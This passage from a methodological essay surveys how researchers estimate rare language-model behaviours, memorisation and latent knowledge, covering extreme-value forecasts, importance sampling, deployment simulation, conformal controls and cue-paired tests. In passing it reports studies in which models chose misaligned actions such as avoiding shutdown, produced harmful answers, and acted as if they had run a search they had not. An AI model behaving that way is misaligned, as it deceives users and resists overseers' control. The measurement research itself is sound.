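6. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as floods and record temperatures. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S falls linearly as the score rises.

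The line means that −ln p, where p is the top prompt's elicitation probability, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an invented example, the top prompt has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ in a sample of 100 and 10⁻⁴ in a sample of 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top prompt in 100,000. A behaviour that almost never appeared in testing would then appear in one answer out of ten for some user.

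They tested the method mainly on requests for information that Anthropic's Claude models are trained to refuse. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

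The Gumbel method did much better in a second test, where the model chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) varied. The average error for the highest probability was 0.06 orders of magnitude. But many of these probabilities were already fairly large, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. On questions where no test prompt had pushed the misaligned choice above 50%, the average error was 0.19.

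An error of a factor of 50 is large for most purposes, but a forecast that far off can still help distinguish a risk near one in a thousand from one near one in a billion. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to rank highest, and Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer forecast would have cost too much. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so the method's accuracy is unknown when users start asking for different things.

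Shigemura's data could not support such a forecast. All five answers per combination were clean, so every estimated elicitation probability is zero. A probability of zero has a score of minus infinity, so no line can be fitted. In their main tests, Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the probability of one fixed target sentence from the model's token probabilities. That takes a single pass through the model and works however small the probability is. An unexplained rescue has no fixed wording, so a researcher would have to sample hundreds or thousands of stories per prompt, and at least ten prompts would have to produce some rescues. Jones and colleagues used similar sampling in a smaller experiment, with 100 to 500 answers per prompt.

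### Estimating rates too low to count

Several teams have since worked on measuring very low rates without enormous samples. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that if an event is rare enough, direct sampling will almost certainly find no occurrences. They instead use importance sampling, a method common in physics. It samples from an altered process that produces the event more often, then weights each result to correct for the alteration. If the altered process writes a certain text 1,000 times as often as the original model, each occurrence of that text counts as one thousandth.

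They demonstrated this on TinyStories, a very small model trained on simple children's stories, by estimating how often it writes text that is hard to read. They cut a story at some point, had the model write a new continuation, and accepted or rejected the change with a probability that favoured difficult text. Many such steps produced a collection of unusually difficult stories, which they reweighted to estimate how common such stories are in normal output. Unlike a simple count, this method needs a numerical score for every text, here a readability formula, and a way to restart the model in the middle of its own writing.

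Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the same principle to safety. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. To reduce the sampling needed, they adjusted the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this altered version and reweighted the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting harmful answers from the unaltered model. However, the method requires the model's weights and token probabilities, so only the companies that make the chatbots in Shigemura's study could use it on them.

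Kim and colleagues instead change how they choose prompts, so that they need fewer answers. A standard count needs about 10 million answers to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. They first draw the names and numbers in a template evenly, see which values appear in the failures, draw those values more often, and repeat. They then reweight the results to estimate the failure rate under even sampling. In the best case, this reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of 156. The method works only if the researcher can describe all the prompts as combinations of known variables and some failures appear early. They left out pairs of models and templates that failed too rarely, so the method would not help a researcher who has yet to see a failure.

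A fourth method needs only the ability to send prompts and read answers, so it works on commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often a model runs on for an extreme length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. They sent 1,000 prompts and found that the longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. They then varied the prompts behind those answers, keeping only variants that also reached 878 tokens, until they had a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of this set reached 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set reached 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% reached the target. The estimated probability is the product of these shares:

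0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This is about one in 3,000, and the procedure used 3,700 answers. Directly counting such answers in a sample of that size would find about one on average, and could easily find none. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%. Eshra and colleagues found that their method agreed well with direct counting in four cases on open models, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

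A researcher needs a graded score to climb in steps like this. An answer of 8,118 tokens is closer to the target than one of 878, but a label of "rescue" or "no rescue" doesn't show how close a story is to the target. For stories, a researcher could use a scale like the five-point rating that Russell and colleagues had a model give for an unbroken chain of causes, but would also need to check whether stories at the bottom of that scale contain unexplained rescues.

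The researcher must also define the distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts by randomly stringing together 40 tokens from another model's vocabulary, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of these prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. They stress that their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

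### Which prompts the bound covers

Researchers can estimate how often a model does something in real use by sampling real prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that showed a certain misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. In 60 comparisons, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

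The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software rather than to changes in what users asked. They found no evidence that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better overall than assuming the previous model's rates, though the forecasts were better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

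Even a sample of this kind can miss rare failures. They put the lowest rate at which they could expect to detect a new misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which is also what the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean conversations. They note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). Their estimates also apply only to the kind of traffic they sampled. When they replaced recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

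Users can also try again after a failure, which makes a test with no successes less reassuring. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied this for AI agents on dangerous multi-step tasks. Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four steps in testing. If every failure in deployment sends it back to the start, the test results support the claim that its risk of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was in the test, which the test cannot check.

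For language models, that assumption can fail when the wording changes slightly. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Shigemura used only 20 different prompts. If the prompt largely determines whether a rescue appears, 20 is the relevant sample size for a claim about other prompts of the same kind, and the exact upper bound is about 17%. This bound also assumes that he drew the 20 at random from the prompts it is meant to cover, but he wrote them himself. Running the same 20 another thousand times would put no limit on how often a miracle appears when a user asks for something else, such as a saint's life.

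## When the request itself supplies the content

A bound on the default rate applies only to the first step of the check. The second step, the extraction prompt, can also mislead, because the prompt may contain the content that the model is supposed to supply.

Shigemura used two extraction prompts. One asked for examples of non-causal explanations, "such as supernatural intervention or unexplained coincidence". The other asked how problems in fiction get solved by metaphysical or supernatural means. He reports that the answers included divine intervention, unexplained coincidences and metaphysical mechanisms, all close to the wording of the prompts. He concludes from these successes that such solutions are "present in model knowledge", but a model could have produced the list by rephrasing the question.

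A model can answer this kind of request by copying words from the prompt, by composing an example from the description in the prompt, or by retrieving something it learned in training, such as the end of Euripides' *Medea*, where the sun god's chariot carries Medea to safety. A count of successful answers does not show which of these the model did. Researchers who study memorisation have done the most work on telling them apart.

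### Repeating a text and remembering it

A model has memorised a piece of training text if its parameters hold that text in some form. The usual evidence is that the model reproduces the text when prompted. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues called a text extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it. They noted in a footnote that many models will repeat a sentence when asked to, which makes every sentence extractable under this definition. Banning requests to repeat would not be enough, since one can also ask a model to put a sentence into lower case. They avoided this problem by using only short prompts.

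Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, deliberately tested the loophole. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chatbot model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and told it to repeat them exactly. It succeeded for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after its training data ended, so the test measured only how well it copies, not how much of Wikipedia it had memorised.

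The request can also supply the content, less obviously, in a test of memorisation that Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024. A program searches for a string of tokens that makes a model produce a given text. If the string is shorter than the text, the method counts the text as memorised. For example, the search found a shorter string for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take."

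Cooper and colleagues ran a version of this search on Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023. They found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token Gretzky line, and a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark about worst-case scenarios that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. The model cannot have memorised a remark made three years after its release. The Brunson prompt was mostly gibberish, but it included the words "worst", "possible scenario" and "THEN go do", all of which are in the remark. The Gretzky prompt shared no words with its target. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but finding a prompt shorter than the line is not enough to show that it did.

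The Brunson result passed only narrowly, and it depended on a looser rule for success. In 11 of 16 runs with the original code, the program reported a success but the model did not then write the text exactly. Cooper and colleagues instead required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token, which for 23 tokens guarantees only about a 9% chance of getting the whole remark. Schwarzschild and colleagues had also tested random strings and news articles from after the training cutoff, and none of these passed. But they ran these checks on different models than they used for their main results, and neither kind of text is much like a famous quotation.

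### Matched controls and the conformal test

Cooper and colleagues recommend running the same procedure on texts that the model cannot have memorised. These matched controls should resemble the text under test in source, format, length and anything else that affects how easily a model produces it. The researcher gives every text a score, usually the probability that the model generates it, and compares the tested text with N controls:

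p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the tested text) / (N + 1)

This is a conformal p-value. Suppose a researcher has 19 controls, and the model gives the tested passage a probability of 0.04. If every control scores lower, p = (1 + 0)/20 = 0.05. If two controls score 0.04 or more, p = (1 + 2)/20 = 0.15. A passage the model had never seen would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first only one time in 20.

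The test makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it needs many controls to support a strong claim. The lowest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 controls and about 0.0002 with 5,000. The guarantee applies to each passage separately, so a researcher who tests 1,000 unseen passages at the 5% level should expect up to about 50 false alarms.

Comparison with controls already accounts for requests to repeat a text, so no special rule against them is necessary. In the Wikipedia example, the model copied about 2,118 of the 3,000 controls, so a successful copy of a training passage gets a p-value of 2,119/3,001, or about 0.71, which is no evidence of memorisation. Anything else that makes a text easy to produce, such as a prompt that reveals part of the text or a predictable ending, should also raise the scores of well-matched controls.

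Cooper and colleagues then ran a more realistic test on the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to the end of the training data in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the original exactly. The table's control floor is the p-value of an exact match, roughly the share of controls the model also continued exactly.

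| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training passages continued exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Control floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the training rate | 24% | 5% |

About a quarter of the ten-token matches that look like memorisation would be expected even if the model had never seen the text. Exact 50-token matches are much rarer but are far better evidence of memorisation, because only one control produced such a match, and its text was later found to be in the training data.

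The difference is clearer with probabilities than with exact matches. To keep false alarms to about one in 1,000, Cooper and colleagues had to require a probability above 0.95 for a ten-token continuation, but only above nine in a million for a 50-token one. A model can guess the end of a common phrase, but it is very unlikely to guess a whole paragraph word for word.

### When the test fails

A passage that fails this test may still be stored in the model in a way that this prompt and score do not detect, so Cooper and colleagues make no claim about passages that fail. The test limits false alarms but does not estimate how many memorised passages it misses.

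Their results for whole books suggest that simple requests fail to reveal much of what a model has memorised. They compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with a novel he published in 2025, after the training data for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B ended. They scored overlapping 50-token stretches of both books, and counted a stretch of the older book as memorised if it scored higher than anything in the newer one. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be almost certain to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per stretch. A stretch at the threshold, with a probability of 10⁻²¹, would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Most of what the model had memorised would therefore never appear in practice, even when the prompt was the preceding 50 tokens of the book.

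The claim also depends on the quality of the controls. If they are harder to predict than the tested text, the threshold will be too low and cause false alarms. Training text in the controls makes the threshold too high, which hides real memorisation. Even recent books can contain training text, because they quote older ones. The control for *The Hunger Games* was its 2025 prequel, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Cooper and colleagues had to find and remove such quotations before setting the threshold.

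### Opening lines and plot summaries

In their study of books in commercial models, Ahmed and colleagues avoided leaking the text they were testing for by supplying very little of it. In their main experiments, they gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, usually from the first sentence or two, and then only asked it to continue. The longest near-verbatim passage they recovered was 9,070 words of the first Harry Potter novel, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the prompt could not have supplied.

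The negative control, the July 2025 novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, failed, but this is only weak evidence because *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in a well-known collection of training texts, also failed at the first stage with all four models. The length of the recovered passages is much stronger evidence.

Researchers disagree more about prompts that describe the content without quoting it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) further trained (fine-tuned) three models to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models detailed summaries of passages from books not used in this training, and sampled 100 answers for each passage. They counted a word of a book as covered if it was part of a run of at least five words that also appeared in an answer. By this measure, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90% of a book.

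Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words are too few and that the summaries may have supplied them. In Cooper's invented example, a book contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary says that a hobbit called Frodo and his friend Sam decide one night to go down to the marsh. A good writer who had never seen the book could easily write the same eight words from that summary. Liu and colleagues discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but this summary shares no such run with the book, so the match would still count.

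Some of Liu and colleagues' results support their claim. When they compared a book with answers that the models had written for a different book, average coverage was 11.1%. In their main experiments, it was 35.2% for models fine-tuned on the same author's other books and 48.5% for models fine-tuned on a different author. The 11.1% figure is a baseline for chance matches but not for leaks from the summaries, since a summary of one book reveals nothing about another. They also found almost no correlation between how much of a passage its summary revealed and the longest match in the answers. This is evidence about leaks only for the longest matches, and most of the coverage comes from matches of five to nine words, which account for 77% of it in one setting and 90% in the other.

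Their best argument against leaks is that GPT-4o, given the same summaries before any fine-tuning, averaged only 7.4% coverage, so the words in the summaries weren't enough for an ordinary chatbot to reconstruct the books. Cooper replies that fine-tuning on novels might make a model better at turning a summary back into a novelist's wording, even for a book it has not memorised.

For some books this hardly matters. Liu and colleagues report that matches of more than 50 words cover 69% of *Coraline* for GPT-4o, and Cooper agrees that very long matches cannot come from rearranging a summary. But in 24 of 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper finds coverage between 20% and 51% and no match longer than 20 words within the passage that the summary described. These results could be mostly memory, mostly leaks or a mixture. Running the whole procedure on a novel published after the models were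 trained would help settle the question, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

### An invented category as a control

Shigemura's prompts are more like these summaries than the opening of a novel, since they describe the requested content. His case is also harder to test, because an unexplained rescue has no original wording, so a researcher can't use the length of a match as evidence. A researcher also can't wait for a new kind of miracle to appear after the models' training ends.

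Memorisation researchers sometimes have a similar problem. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so no perfect control exists for the ones he wrote. Cooper and colleagues suggest using the closest available texts, such as other mysteries, and stating that the match is loose. When testing for a kind of content, a researcher can go further and invent a category that is absent from the training data.

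Suppose the control prompt asked for examples of problems being solved by an exchange, such as traded weights or swapped shadows. A model might answer with a story in which a boulder blocks a mountain road until it trades weights with the feather in a traveller's hat, and the traveller then pushes the boulder aside with one finger. Nobody has taught the model this category, so it has to construct the example from the prompt and its general knowledge.

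The control prompt should give as much help as the original, with similar wording and the same number of named examples. The researcher should run it equally often and mark the answers by the same rule. The researcher should also check that the category is new. A person and an object trading their ageing would be a poor choice, because in Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* a portrait grows old in place of its owner.

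If the models succeeded equally often with exchanges and with unexplained rescues, success on request would be no evidence that they had learned rescues from their training data. Equal rates close to 100% would be especially uninformative, because the task might be too easy to reveal a difference. The researcher could then ask for something harder, such as ten distinct examples.

If the models did better with rescues than with exchanges, experience from training could be one reason. Exchanges might also be harder to understand, or a confusing prompt might cause more failures. A researcher could check this by showing the models good and bad examples and asking which ones fit the definition. If the models recognise exchanges as reliably as rescues but produce fewer of them, confusion is a less likely explanation.

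One invented category would not be enough, because it might happen to be unusually easy or hard. With a single control, the conformal p-value cannot be below 1/2. With 19 invented categories, it would be 0.05 if the models did better with rescues than with any of them. This figure would be only a rough guide, though. The guarantee holds only if the real category would be just like one more control had the models never learned it, and a newly invented category may differ from one that storytellers have used for thousands of years.

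The content of the answers may be more informative than the success rate. A model that mentions Medea's escape in the sun god's chariot has supplied a title, a character and a plot that were not in the prompt, and anyone can check them against the play. Like a long verbatim match, such details are evidence that the model learned the material. Shigemura's second prompt, which asks for examples from fiction, may well have produced some. If so, the model's unpublished answers contain better evidence of learning than the number of successes he reports.

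### Composing as a capability

A good reply is that composing an example from a description is also a capability. If the question is whether a model can write about unexplained rescues, it doesn't matter whether it remembers one or makes one up, just as a novelist can write a ghost story about a ghost they invented.

Memorisation is different because the claim is about one particular text. If a model writes a sentence from a novel only because the prompt gave it all the words, it has not shown that it has memorised the novel. But writing a new miracle is enough to show that a model can write one. The weakest of the four conclusions, that the model can produce the content on request, therefore holds even if the model does just as well on the invented categories. The second conclusion, that the model learned the content in training, needs other evidence.

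The reply does not cover plain copying. If a prompt mentions supernatural intervention and the model answers "supernatural intervention", the answer shows only that the model can repeat the words. A researcher can rule this out by asking for something the prompt doesn't specify, for example a supernatural rescue for a baker who can't pay the rent. If the model writes that the statue of a saint in the shop window begins to weep gold coins, the prompt has supplied only the kind of solution.

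What a request supplies thus affects what its success can show:

| The request supplies | The model has to add | Success is evidence that the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full text | Nothing | Can copy |
| A category and named examples of it | Possibly nothing | Can at least rephrase the prompt |
| A category and a new situation | A solution that fits both | Can compose this kind of content |
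| The opening of a book | Long passages of the original | Memorised those passages |

Whether a model composes or retrieves also affects how well a developer can stop it from producing a kind of content by deleting every example from the training data. Deletion should work well against verbatim copies of a novel, but it might do little about unexplained rescues if the model can put one together from what it knows about saints, coins and debts.

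When a request supplies much of the content, the result can also overstate what a user would get from the model. Cooper points out that Liu and colleagues needed the books to write their summaries, so a reader without the book could not have used the same prompts. Similarly, if an evaluator's prompt already contains the difficult steps of a dangerous procedure, a correct answer doesn't show that the model would help someone who doesn't know those steps.

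If the model composes its response on request, it is also harder to say what it left out of its ordinary answers. A memorised passage is a definite text stored in the model, and it either appears in an answer or doesn't. But a model that makes up each rescue on request may have had no finished rescue to leave out. "Learned but not expressed" could then mean only that the model had the general skill to write a miracle and wrote something else.

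## Paired tests: the same knowledge requested and left to the model

A one-off request can differ from the default prompt in several ways at once, as when Shigemura's follow-up asked for lists of examples instead of stories and advice. To avoid this problem in a paired test, the researcher gives the model the same item once with a cue and once without, and tries to keep everything else the same.

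### Children who rehearsed on request

The design comes from child psychology. In 1966 John Flavell and two colleagues wanted to know whether young children repeat the names of things to themselves to remember them. They tested 60 children, 20 each from kindergarten, second grade and fifth grade. *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)* (Elliott, Morey and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure in detail. An experimenter pointed to some of seven pictures, one every two seconds. The child then had to point to the same pictures in the same order, either immediately or after 15 seconds.

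Nobody suggested that the children say the names, and they never had to speak. During the 15 seconds, they wore a toy space helmet with a visor that covered their eyes but not their mouths, while an experimenter trained in lip-reading watched them. The researchers had chosen pictures whose names are easy to lip-read, such as "pipe" and "flag".

The kindergartners almost never said the names, and the older children said them more often. Flavell and colleagues called this a production deficiency, meaning that young children do not produce a helpful behaviour on their own at the right moment. *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children* describes the rival explanation, a mediational deficiency, in which a young child who does say the words at the right time is less able than an older child to use them.

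To tell the two apart, a researcher has to get the children to rehearse and see whether it helps. Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell did this in 1967 with children in St Paul, Minnesota. With a little instruction, the children who had not rehearsed began to, and then remembered as much as those who had rehearsed unprompted. But when the experimenters let them choose, more than half stopped rehearsing. *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children* reports that even preschoolers rehearsed when encouraged, and that rehearsing between seeing the pictures and recalling them improved their memory.

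These results separate a request's effect on whether the behaviour occurs from its effect on whether the behaviour helps. They also show that a request's effect can be brief. This is almost guaranteed for a language model, because a prompt does not change the model's parameters and the next conversation starts without it.

The finding that kindergartners hardly ever rehearse has held up less well. Elliott and colleagues repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories, with 977 children according to Boys Town, one of the institutions involved. A substantial share of five- and six-year-olds rehearsed at least sometimes, and those who did remembered more than those who did not. Older children again rehearsed more.

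Part of the difference may come from how many chances the children had to rehearse. Flavell's kindergartners saw at most six lists before the experimenters asked them to name anything, and the children in the replication saw 16. A child with a 10% chance of rehearsing each list has a 47% chance of rehearsing at least once in six lists and an 81% chance in 16. *The development of memory maintenance strategies* mentions another possibility, that children of any age can rehearse if the list is short enough for them. In that case, whether a child seems to have the deficiency depends on how hard the test is.

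### Cultural knowledge with and without a country

OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, answers "orange". If the question mentions Japan, where most pumpkins are green, it answers "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localisation gap. They measured it with questions that offer two answers, one American and one from another country, and they wrote each question in four versions:

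| | In English | In Turkish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No country named | "In which city do I most likely live?" (Chicago or Istanbul) | The same question, translated |
| Country named | "I live in Turkey", then the question | The same text, translated |

They did the same for Russian, French and Bengali, and also asked American versions in English. Other questions were about likely first names, food, drink and customs. The gap compares the bottom-left version with the top-right one:

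gap = P(local answer | country + English question) − P(local answer | translated question)

For most of the seven models, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points for Bengali with Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 35 points for Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and 22 points for the 27-billion version. For Meta's Llama 3.1, it was 37 points with 8 billion parameters and 20 points with 70 billion.

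Veselovsky and colleagues also tested putting a single culturally specific word, such as the name of a local dish or currency, in front of the translated question instead of a full sentence about the user's country. The gap still fell sharply for all models and languages. Such a word usually reveals less about the answer than a country's name does, but one of the four words for each culture was a city, and one of the four sets of questions asks which city the user lives in.

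Much of the gap can be explained by the information that the sentence "I live in Turkey" gives the model, without assuming that the models know about Turkey but default to America unless reminded. Nobody can tell which city a stranger lives in without some clue, and the stranger's language is only a moderately good one. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt named no country.

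The American questions support this explanation. Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer to these questions 60% of the time without any indication of the country, and 90% of the time with the country named. Guessing would give 50%. A model that assumed its users were American would have answered them well without any context. Gemma's scores without context for the other four countries were similar, between 55% and 62%, which looks more like uncertainty than a firm American default.

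The size of the gap also varied with the type of question. For the same model, naming the country raised the share of local answers from 43% to 100% for cities, but only from 75% to 86% for questions from CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge. The gap is still a real problem for users, since someone who asks a chatbot in Turkish about lunch would be better served by an answer suited to Turkey. But it is weaker evidence than it seems that a model has knowledge it fails to use.

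### Separating the language from the cue

The main gap has another weakness, because it changes two things at once. The successful prompt names the country and is in English, while the default prompt does neither. With TR for Turkish and EN for English, one can split the gap into two parts:

gap = [P(EN, country) − P(TR, country)] + [P(TR, country) − P(TR, no country)]

The first bracket is the effect of the language when both prompts name the country. It may be large simply because the model reads English better than Turkish. The second bracket is the effect of naming the country when both prompts are in Turkish, and it is the one that matters for whether the model has knowledge it doesn't use.

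In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of language alone. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and in 13 other languages. Some questions were about a particular culture, and others needed no local knowledge. The cultural questions named the country whether they were in English or another language, so that cue stayed the same.

The two kinds of question may differ in difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues did not compare raw scores. They fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives each question a difficulty b and each language model an ability θ:

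P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They estimated a separate θ for each combination of language and type of question, then took a difference between differences:

knowledge gap = (θ local − θ English, cultural questions) − (θ local − θ English, general questions)

The general questions measure how much better the model handles English. Subtracting that difference is meant to leave only the advantage of asking about a culture in its own language. The average results were:

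| Languages | General questions | Cultural questions | Knowledge gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

Negative numbers in the middle columns mean that the models did better in English. For general questions, the average over all models and languages was −0.79. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time in English, a drop of that size would mean it gets the question right about 51% of the time in the other language. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have better access to local knowledge in the local language, and that weak command of the language hides this in ordinary scores.

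Translation may exaggerate the size of this effect. The general questions come from a collection translated from English, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions from the local language into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder, it lowers the local-language score on the general questions and the English score on the cultural ones, and both errors make the knowledge gap larger. Zhang and colleagues assume that translation leaves difficulty unchanged. They had native speakers discard poor translations, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

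Their results still help interpret the localisation gap. The models probably did worse in Bengali than in English even with the country named, so part of the 68 points for Aya 8B may come from poor Bengali. On French cultural questions, the models did better in French than in English, by 0.42 on the ability scale. The localisation gap for French may therefore understate the effect of naming the country, because the successful prompt was in English, the weaker language for these questions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and mostly different models. Zhang and colleagues also did not ask cultural questions without naming the country, so they did not measure what naming it adds.

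### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they do

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want or know. A model might correctly identify a person's belief when asked, then ignore that belief when predicting what the person will do. Psychologists call the ability to identify a belief "explicit theory of mind" and the ability to use it to predict behavior "applied theory of mind".

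Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test of both from 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions about each story, with two possible answers each:

- Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
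- Judgement: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The tests covered models up to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the awareness questions correctly, 64.4% of the behaviour questions and 40.0% of the judgement questions. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest behaviour score, 84.1%.

They then tried a reminder. After the model answered the awareness question, they put that question and the model's answer into the prompt for the next question. This is a neater cue than "I live in Turkey" because the added answer comes from the model. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test on three smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row is from Saxena and colleagues, and the others are from Gu and colleagues.

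| | Awareness | Behaviour | With reminder | Judgement | With reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 28.9 | 63.2 | 26.2 | 34.0 |

The reminder helped every model, but a vaguer one had little effect. When Gu and colleagues told GPT-4o in general terms to consider the mental states of everyone involved, its behaviour score fell from 49.5% to 47.3%.

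Guessing would give 50% on all of these questions, so scores of 15% and 29% mean the models were consistently choosing the wrong answer rather than guessing. They answered as if Mary knew about the mould because the story mentions it. In an example from Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o reasons step by step about a neighbour who sees a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. It concludes that the neighbour will keep away and call animal control, without considering that the neighbour doesn't know the snake is there.

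The near-perfect awareness scores are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. In every SimpleToM story the main character is unaware of the problem, so a model that always answered "no" to the awareness question would score 100%. A tendency to answer "no" may have raised the score of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. It scored 91.8% on awareness, while the version with 3 billion scored 62.1%, and it would be surprising if the smaller model understood the stories so much better.

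A matched set of stories in which the character does know would settle this. For example, Mary might see the chips through a clear bag. Harding and Sharadin test whether a model is trying in the same way, by checking that its answer changes when a relevant part of the input changes. Without these stories, Llama 3.1 8B's 99.4% is an upper estimate of how often it recognises what a character knows.

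The scores also depend on how they are measured. For Llama 3.1 8B, Gu and colleagues report 88.1% for awareness and 38.5% for behaviour, a gap of about 50 points, while Saxena and colleagues report a gap of about 70. For judgement, Gu and colleagues report 54.6% and Saxena and colleagues report 26.2%. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer, which may account for some of the difference.

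### Why recovery does not prove prior knowledge

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a prediction, or it may have the relevant social knowledge but not apply it consistently. The rise from 28.9% to 63.2% seems to favour the second explanation, but they conclude only that ordinary testing understates what the model can achieve. They note that recovery does not establish that the model had already encoded everything it needed.

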